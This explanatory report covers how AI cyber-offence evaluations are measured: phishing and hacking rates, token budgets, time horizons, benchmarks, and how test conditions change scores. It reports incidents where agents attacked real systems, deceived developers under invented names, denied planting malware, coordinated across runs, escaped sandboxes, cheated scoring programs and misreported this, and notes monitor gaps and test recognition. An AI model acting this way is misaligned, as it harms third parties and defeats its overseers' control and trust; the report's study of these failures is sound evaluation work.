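Testers can measure phishing and hacking separately and multiply the success rates, but this is accurate only if the chance of a successful hack doesn't depend on which employee was fooled. Suppose an agent fools 27% of a company's employees and, in a separate test, gets from a stolen account to the customer contracts 27% of the time. Multiplying gives a chance of about 7% that an email to a random employee will lead to the theft of the contracts.

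The true figure could be much higher or lower, because it depends on who falls for the email. Suppose half of the staff work in factories and half in offices, and the agent fools 50% of the factory workers but only 4% of the office staff. If a factory account leads to the contracts 4% of the time and an office account 50% of the time, the combined attack succeeds 2% of the time. If those last two rates are swapped, it succeeds about 13% of the time. In both cases, the agent would score 27% on each step when tested separately.

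Hacking can also make deception easier. In the CISA exercise, the emails that fooled employees came from an internal address that the team had gained by hacking. A trial in which strangers write to volunteers doesn't measure how well an agent would deceive people if it had a trusted address and a company's internal information.

Deception can replace some of the hacking. Verizon describes a common kind of breach in which an attacker posing as a help-desk worker persuades an employee to share control of a computer. The attacker then works through approved tools without running any malicious code. A model might do this well while scoring poorly on tests of both exploiting software flaws and writing phishing emails that people click on.

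To measure such attacks, testers would have to include people in the simulated network. They could recruit volunteers to act as staff at a simulated company and let the agent write only to them. The volunteers would know they were in an exercise and might be unusually suspicious, and a single run could take days. But the test would show whether an agent tries deception without being told to, chooses a useful person to deceive and makes good use of the access it gains, none of which the separate tests measure.

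The effect of leaving people out depends on where a test begins. If the agent starts inside the network, the test is easier because the agent doesn't have to break in, but harder because it can't deceive anyone later. If the agent starts outside, leaving out deception only removes possible ways in. In both cases, an agent that succeeds does so without deceiving anyone, so the absence of employees is no reason to doubt its success.

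An agent's failure on a test without people is harder to interpret. Suppose an agent can break into Tollgate through its software 10% of the time and by deceiving an employee 20% of the time. If the two methods succeed independently and the agent tries both, it gets in 28% of the time, but a test without people would measure only the 10%. If the agent can't exploit Tollgate's software at all, it will fail every run of that test but still get into the real company 20% of the time by deceiving an employee.

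## Internet access and containment: the risk of a more realistic test

An agent that can reach real people may try to deceive them even if nobody has asked it to. This happened at AISI in July 2026, in a test where agents had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI chose both settings to measure what the models could really do, but they also increased the harm the test could cause.

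### Why testers allow both

Tollgate's attackers constantly use the internet to look up the manual for an unfamiliar server, download tools and read about the company's staff. An agent without a connection can't do any of this, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with the same model. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could fetch the tools they needed and work under much the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

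Developers run programs called classifiers alongside their public models to block misuse, such as requests to write malware. If the classifier stays on during a test, a low score may mean only that the classifier works. That is useful to know about the public product, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the model after getting around the classifier. Developers therefore let trusted testers switch it off.

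Safeguards-off testing usually leaves the model's own safety training in place. Developers can make "helpful-only" versions without that training, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models that attacked real systems in three of the company's tests were not helpful-only versions. A model with safety training may still hold back, so even a safeguards-off score may slightly understate what the model can do. The training also gave testers some confidence that agents would behave sensibly on the open internet.

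Even a small risk per run adds up, because testers do so many runs. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack on a real system, 10,000 independent runs would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by testing seven models on the two ranges, in a total of 122 runs. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

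Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who reproduces part of AISI's technical report on it, writes that the agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the project's code and emailed the two maintainers under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then waited a few minutes before posting a favourable review from a second account, so that the review would look independent.

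A maintainer refused the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and ran it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

The agents also affected one another's runs. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. This is a problem for measurement as well as safety. Testers can reset their own machines after each run but not the internet, so a later agent may get further because of something an earlier one left behind.

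AISI gives several causes. The task was hard and the agents were persistent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe it had to go beyond what the testers intended to solve the task. Some agents with the right instructions behaved the same way, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet, and it did not rule out social engineering. AISI says that with earlier models it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary.

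Nobody was watching the runs live. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Given the open access and missing filters, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The choice of model seems to have mattered too. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models, although the comparison is rough because some agents built on others' work.

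### Agents that broke out of a closed test

OpenAI's incident, earlier the same month, began in a test that was supposed to have no internet access. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly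 wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could cheat it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attacking agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

As at AISI, tasks that looked impossible were part of the cause, and the agents that caused the trouble were mostly ones that were stuck. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved were about 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on their message board. Some tasks really were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw.

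OpenAI also missed early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' message board on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

The independent investigation was narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, examined events only up to 13 July and could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so the report is much better evidence of what happened that week than of how often such behaviour occurs.

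### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, all in test environments supplied by Irregular. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it found a real company with the same name and broke into it, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 then used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying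 the company as real.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. OpenAI also reported that one of its models had exploited a real website in a test run by Irregular, again because the fictional target had the same name as the site. Digital Health Insights mentions that Meta disclosed a breach of an outside company during a test in early August.

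### Did the agents know that the targets were real?

AISI says it can't be certain when its agents understood they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. This affects how to interpret the incident, because an agent that takes a real maintainer for a character in the exercise has misunderstood its situation, while one that knows the maintainer is real is willing to harm a stranger to finish a task.

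It is hard to tell whether a model attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic gave that explanation in July for attacks by its own models, which had often written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. It withdrew the explanation in September, after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

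Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearly stating what was allowed might therefore have prevented much of the harm in that case, but perhaps not in the case of Mythos 5.

These experiments are stronger evidence than the original incidents because the researchers could change one thing and compare the results, but models may recognize that they are in a simulation. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows whether they would have stopped on the real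 internet.

By October, Anthropic and AISI had both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They still disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell that they were in a test.

Test conditions can also greatly change an agent's behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around an ExploitGym task. Using the public ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt could reduce this behaviour more than 100-fold. Results from a bare research set-up are therefore a poor guide to how often the public product would behave this way.

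### What an accident shows about ability

The targets in these incidents were real organisations rather than cyber ranges built for a test. Hugging Face is the strongest example. Its servers were in use, no one had designed a route through them, and the agents got in partly by finding previously unknown flaws. This is direct evidence that AI agents can carry out a serious intrusion outside a simulation.

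Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and some had budgets large enough to run for days, so their results do not show that one agent could do the same. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group's joint projects reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A criminal who could afford only a few runs might not get nearly as far.

Anthropic's incidents required less skill. The models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. These cases are better evidence of how poorly some organisations protect themselves than of the models' skill. When Anthropic published, it had reached two of the three organisations affected by the first incidents. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and Tollgate might not have noticed either.

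The AISI incident provides some evidence on deception that ordinary hacking tests don't. An agent chose to deceive people without being told to, picked its own targets and kept going when they challenged it. But it failed to persuade them, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes how coincidental matches had led it to two developers with no connection to the exercise. One failed campaign isn't enough to estimate how often better-targeted ones would succeed.

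None of the incidents gives a useful rate. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first search found attacks on real systems in 6 of 141,006 runs. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, largely because they measure different things. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and set a very hard task, whereas Anthropic's total included every run in which the model could have obtained access, whether or not it did. Siddik also warns that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures do not establish how often such incidents recur.

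The testers also found the incidents after the fact, by looking for signs of trouble, so they are more likely to have missed quiet or failed attempts than dramatic ones. Without knowing how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter, nobody can calculate a success rate, which matters for measuring ability. In Anthropic's third incident, the agent could also try thousands of targets until it got into one. A gang might come across Tollgate in a similar way, but the incident is little evidence of whether the agent could break into a company chosen in advance.

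### Safer tests and their cost in realism

Testers have since tightened their rules. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's cyber tests, but staff now have to justify it each time. AISI is also building finer network controls into its ranges. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, except for the connection to the model itself, and to check this before every evaluation. Testers can still switch off the misuse filters, which makes containment more important.

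Testers can recover some of the lost realism by putting tools and reference material inside the test environment, but this is also risky. OpenAI gave its agents an internal service for installing software, and they escaped through flaws in it. A completely closed environment is easier to secure. The Astra models broke into Zero Energy without internet access, so the restriction did not hide their ability, but it could hide that of a weaker model that would have succeeded after looking something up.

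AISI and Anthropic also want testers to confirm that every task has a solution. This removes one reason for an agent to look outside the test, but it is hard to do for a range with no planted path. The surest way is to have human experts break into the network first, which would take time and might still fail. Testers could also let the agent report that it has found no way in, and OpenAI is training its models to stop safely when a task seems broken. But a model that stops early may score lower than it could, and testers may mistake its caution for a lack of skill.

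Writing clearer prompts takes less work. Anthropic tells testers to list the permitted targets and actions, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. That claim was false in Anthropic's own incidents and may have made the models less likely to treat real systems as real. Listing the targets makes the test somewhat easier, because it gives the agent information that Tollgate's attackers would have to discover. A rule against contacting people makes the test harder, because the agent can't use deception to get in.

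The last major change is live monitoring. OpenAI now requires an automated system to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

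However, monitoring has gaps. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. But a separate monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the agent had described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated that as true.

Stopping runs also makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 succeed, 40 fail and the monitor stops 20. The success rate is 40% if testers count the stopped runs as failures and 50% if they leave them out. It could have been as high as 60% had every stopped run gone on to succeed by permitted means. Testers should publish the number of stopped runs alongside the score, especially when comparing models, because a model that breaks the rules more often will have more runs stopped.

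## Budgets, tools and cheating: how test conditions move the score

Stopped runs, the token budget, the tools, the person using them and how testers treat cheating can all change the same model's score. Comparing two scores therefore makes sense only if the test conditions were similar.

### Token budgets

Testers cap the token budget to control costs and make results comparable. Until late 2025 the cap mattered little, because a model that got stuck early usually stayed stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that newer models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

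The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add a little over five points. Someone who saw only the 5% result might conclude that the model was almost useless to a criminal.

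*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports similar results from a larger set of runs. Ten models attempted 71 CTF challenges with a cap of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the cap. A model counted as improving if it gained at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, so some may have been improving slowly. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

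Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap is more likely to cut them off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. A task ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low cap is therefore most likely to hide a model's ability to complete the tasks that most resemble an attack on Tollgate.

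Criminals can afford such budgets. AISI's runs with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If every attempt uses its whole budget, a $10 budget with a 25% success rate costs $40 per success, and a $20 budget with a 30% success rate costs about $67. The smaller budget is better value, but the difference is tiny compared with the ransom a gang might hope to get from Tollgate.

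The gains from a large budget would probably be smaller against active defenders, who make every retry risky.

In the CTF runs, the agent also learned whether each flag it submitted was correct. The same paper found that, on a set of hard academic questions, letting the model submit more than one answer added 25 points when it learned whether each was right and 9 points when it did not. The researchers did not make this comparison for hacking. An attacker at Tollgate would get such feedback on a stolen password but not on a stolen file.

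### Scaffolds and elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's best performance, including choosing the budget and the scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks. They pick a scaffold that suits the model and fix failures unrelated to ability before running the main test.

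It is hard to say how much of a score comes from scaffold engineering. When AISI ran older and newer models in the same type of scaffold, the newer ones still gained more from large budgets, which suggests that the models themselves had improved. But AISI could not quantify the scaffold's contribution. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a success rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks the model could solve with better engineering.

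A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that a model is safe, since a well-funded group could spend months on its scaffold. Extensive elicitation may also produce a high score that overstates what an amateur could do with the same model, so researchers have to test amateurs to find that out.

### People with chatbots, then an agent without them

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a randomised trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, who attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three attack chains of different difficulty.

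AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed the chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

AI may have helped despite these results. Suppose that in a trial, 48% of 40 novices with AI finish, compared with 30% of 40 novices without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 39 points, so the result is not statistically significant, even though the true effect could be large. On the harder chains, where nearly everyone fails, a study also can't detect help that gets people only part of the way.

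Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have helped people more with the basic skills or motivation to get started than with later steps. The models' safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured what people could do with safeguards on, unlike AISI's range tests.

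RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The participants had had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes hung.

At least three things changed between the two studies. The models were newer, and they ran as agents that could execute commands themselves, whereas the participants had used chatbots and had to carry out the advice. There was also no novice in charge who might misunderstand an answer or give up. Because all three changed together, we can't tell from these studies how much each one mattered. To separate their effects, researchers would have to run the older models as agents, give novices the newer models as chatbots, and let novices operate the agent.

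The retest was also flawed, because one model used progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Some of the speed may therefore have come from targets that were already partly broken into.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, since the prompts required no expertise, but no novices took part in the retest. The trial suggests that novices need the most help getting started, and an agent that does the work itself removes much of that difficulty. The trial also shows how quickly uplift results go out of date. When RAND published it on 28 May 2026, Opus 4.6 had already been available for about three months.

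### Time horizons

Success rates depend on which tasks the testers choose, so researchers also describe ability by the length of task a model can handle. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

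To estimate a horizon, testers time experts on each task, run the model on all the tasks, and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For a chance of 80%, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two hours. A horizon means little unless the reader knows which reliability it refers to.

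AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the 80% horizon on its self-contained hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. In that study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

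AISI and Lyptus both measured time horizons with small budgets, of 2.5 million and 2 million tokens respectively. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million, its estimated horizon for the leading models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. If horizons double every 4.7 months, gains of that size would otherwise take about a year.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget would therefore double about every three months at the larger one.

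AISI keeps the low cap because it makes models comparable over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, the estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in the set. Mythos Preview completed all six in every run with just 2.5 million tokens, a much higher success rate than a two-hour horizon would predict.

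*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how uncertainty in the human times affects the method's results on METR's software tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. For example, accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

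*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a task's difficulty for AI models doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

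Even an accurate horizon would be a weak guide to how a model would do against Tollgate. The experts' times come from self-contained tasks with a clear goal, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest. In a real network, an attacker spends many hours waiting for an administrator to log in or searching folders that contain nothing useful. Waiting takes no skill, and an agent may search much faster than a person, so a network that takes a human team a week could be easier for an agent than a puzzle that takes one expert a day.

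A horizon is also an average over tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR looked at its results on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could tell which third Tollgate belonged to just from knowing that it would take an expert two hours.

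METR's experts came to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer, so their times overstate how long someone familiar with the work would need. This is a common objection to time horizons, but it applies less to hacking than to other work. Tollgate's attackers, for example, don't know its network either.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. The update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), covers AI research, not hacking. But an intrusion also requires judgment, such as deciding which files are worth stealing, and puzzles that a program can score rarely test it.

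### Cheating

An agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target, and probed the testing software to see if it would leak the answer. In one test that a fault had made impossible to solve, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert.

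Every model in the analysis tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the highest rate for GPT-5.4, at 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6% and GPT-5.5 at 11.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones.

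These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14% of GPT-5.4's successes were false. They are also minimum figures, because AISI searched the records with another AI model, which may have missed some cases.

Cheating is a particular problem in hacking tests because it takes the same skill the tests are meant to measure. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) that the test environment therefore has to be more secure than the target. Otherwise, breaking into the scoring program may be the easiest way to get the flag. An agent that does this has shown real hacking ability, but Tollgate has no scoring program to break into, and the result doesn't show whether the agent could have beaten the intended target.

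The effect on a score can be enormous. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
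| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

All three rows use the same model and runs. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure avoids crediting the model with ability it hasn't shown, but it can understate ability, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The best remedy, if there is time, is to fix the loophole and run the task again.

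Testers find cheating by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did. METR searches them with AI models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. AISI says its staff manually review the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. Its July findings are therefore more reason to distrust scores that nobody has checked than to distrust AISI's own.

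To detect cheating, a reviewer has to look at the commands a model ran, because the model's own account is unreliable. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. More capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to recognise from the commands.

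Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest two further checks. Testers can hide random strings, called canaries, in places that an honest agent has no reason to look. If a canary turns up in a run, the agent has looked somewhere it should not have. Before the real test, testers can also tell an agent to cheat and see whether it succeeds within a set budget, such as $10,000. If it fails, cheating is less likely in runs that cost far less, though the environment could still be insecure.

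Larger budgets may make cheating more common, because they give the agent more time to study its surroundings. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents on a web-search benchmark that began to recognise the test after about 30 million tokens and then searched online for its specification. Evaluators who raise the budget to measure ability more fully may therefore also need to read more transcripts to check for cheating.

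### When a model recognises a test

A model that knows it is in a test might cheat, behave better than usual or deliberately do worse (sandbagging). METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. In April 2026, AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and trying to hide from it where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators probably was.

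A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and none of this evidence measures how recognition affects a hacking score. Any CTF is also recognisable as a test because the task is to find a flag, so recognition alone isn't a reason to discard the result. The concern is greater when a model fails, because a low score could reflect either a lack of skill or a decision not to use it.

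### What a report has to state

AISI and Irregular ask testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, so that readers can tell a weak model from a tightly restricted test. A July note by METR (2026) similarly argues that when scores keep rising with spending, the measure of ability has to take spending into account. Budgets are only part of what a reader needs:

| Condition | What to report |
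|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, and which safeguards were on |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and cost, with success rates at several budgets |
| Attempts | The number of runs, how much they varied, and any feedback on wrong answers |
| Tools and prompt | The scaffold, internet access, hints and rules |
| People | Who operated the model, their skill, and any help they gave it |
| Target | The starting point, defenders, planted paths and known faults |
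| Human times | How many experts the testers timed, and which times are estimates |
| Cheating | How testers looked for it, how often they found it, and the score under each treatment |

The exact version matters because a model can change without getting a new name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two rounds of range tests.

A good report can include the most important test conditions in the claim itself. AISI, for example, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if it has 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble AISI's own.

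## Tests on live systems and evidence from real attacks

AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies only to tasks like AISI's, and Tollgate's network wasn't designed to resemble them. To learn whether test scores predict performance on such a network, we need results from systems that weren't built for testing.

More realistic evidence comes from less controlled conditions. In a laboratory, testers can give every model the same copy of a system and count every failure. On a working network, they can still choose the agent and watch what it does, but they can't reset the network afterwards. After a real attack, investigators usually have only the traces the attacker left, and they seldom learn about failed attempts.

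### Counting every flaw instead of one flag

A penetration tester working for Tollgate would keep looking after finding the first way in, because the company wants a list of everything it should fix. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes scoring agents by the same standard. Conde, Mendes and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, published the method as EthiBench.

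Experts first list the known flaws in an application. The agent then attacks it and reports what it finds, and a second model compares each report with the list. An algorithm pairs reports with flaws one to one, so an agent that reports the same flaw three times gets credit once. Experts regularly review the reports that match nothing, because the agent may have found a real flaw they missed. When the researchers checked the matching on 50 reports experts had already sorted, it made about one mistake.

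They tried the method on three applications with 108 listed flaws. One was a CTF puzzle with a single flag, but the experts listed 20 flaws in it. Ordinary scoring would have recorded only whether the agent got the flag.

The researchers ran nine combinations of model and scaffold three times each, and no combination found all the known flaws in a single run. Merging the three runs helped some combinations much more than others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold called Strix, merging nearly doubled the share of flaws found, and most reports were still correct. With the same model in another scaffold, PentAGI, the merged runs contained so many false reports that they scored lower than the average single run on a measure that favours accuracy.

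This scoring measures an agent's usefulness to defenders better than its usefulness to attackers. An agent that finds 20 of 108 flaws has done a poor job for Tollgate, but a gang may need only one of those 20.

All three of EthiBench's targets are applications that somebody made vulnerable on purpose, although the paper's title suggests targets found in the wild. EthiBench therefore improves the scoring more than the realism of the targets.

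### Real phones and databases in a laboratory

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built from real systems, including physical phones, databases and browsers. In one challenge, the agent controls a phone app with no special permissions and must get a file from the Downloads folder. Irregular has not planted a flaw and doesn't tell the agent where to look. A hidden string confirms success, as in a CTF. Some challenges use an old version of a program with a known flaw, so they test exploiting flaws more than finding them.

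Without a planted path, nobody knows in advance how hard a challenge is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as the complexity of the system, how closely researchers have already examined it, and how many flaws an attack would probably need to combine. Irregular reports these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
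| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were not very good. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular expects individual predictions to be wrong and recommends judging a model by its results on the whole set. The zero for elite challenges is hard to interpret because some of them may have no findable solution.

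Astra's overall improvement is much clearer. It solved 38% of all the challenges, compared with Sol's 15%. On Irregular's smaller, well-defined tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra had scored 100% and Sol 85%. Both models did well on those tasks but failed most of the challenges on real systems.

Astra also found previously unknown flaws. One, in a widely used database, let an attacker who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Another let an attacker run code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Against a normal browser, the attacker would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

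FrontierCyber doesn't yet test whether an agent can avoid detection, although Irregular suggests adding this. Its scores also go out of date because vendors patch some flaws and publish details of others, which can make the same challenge harder or easier within months. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time.

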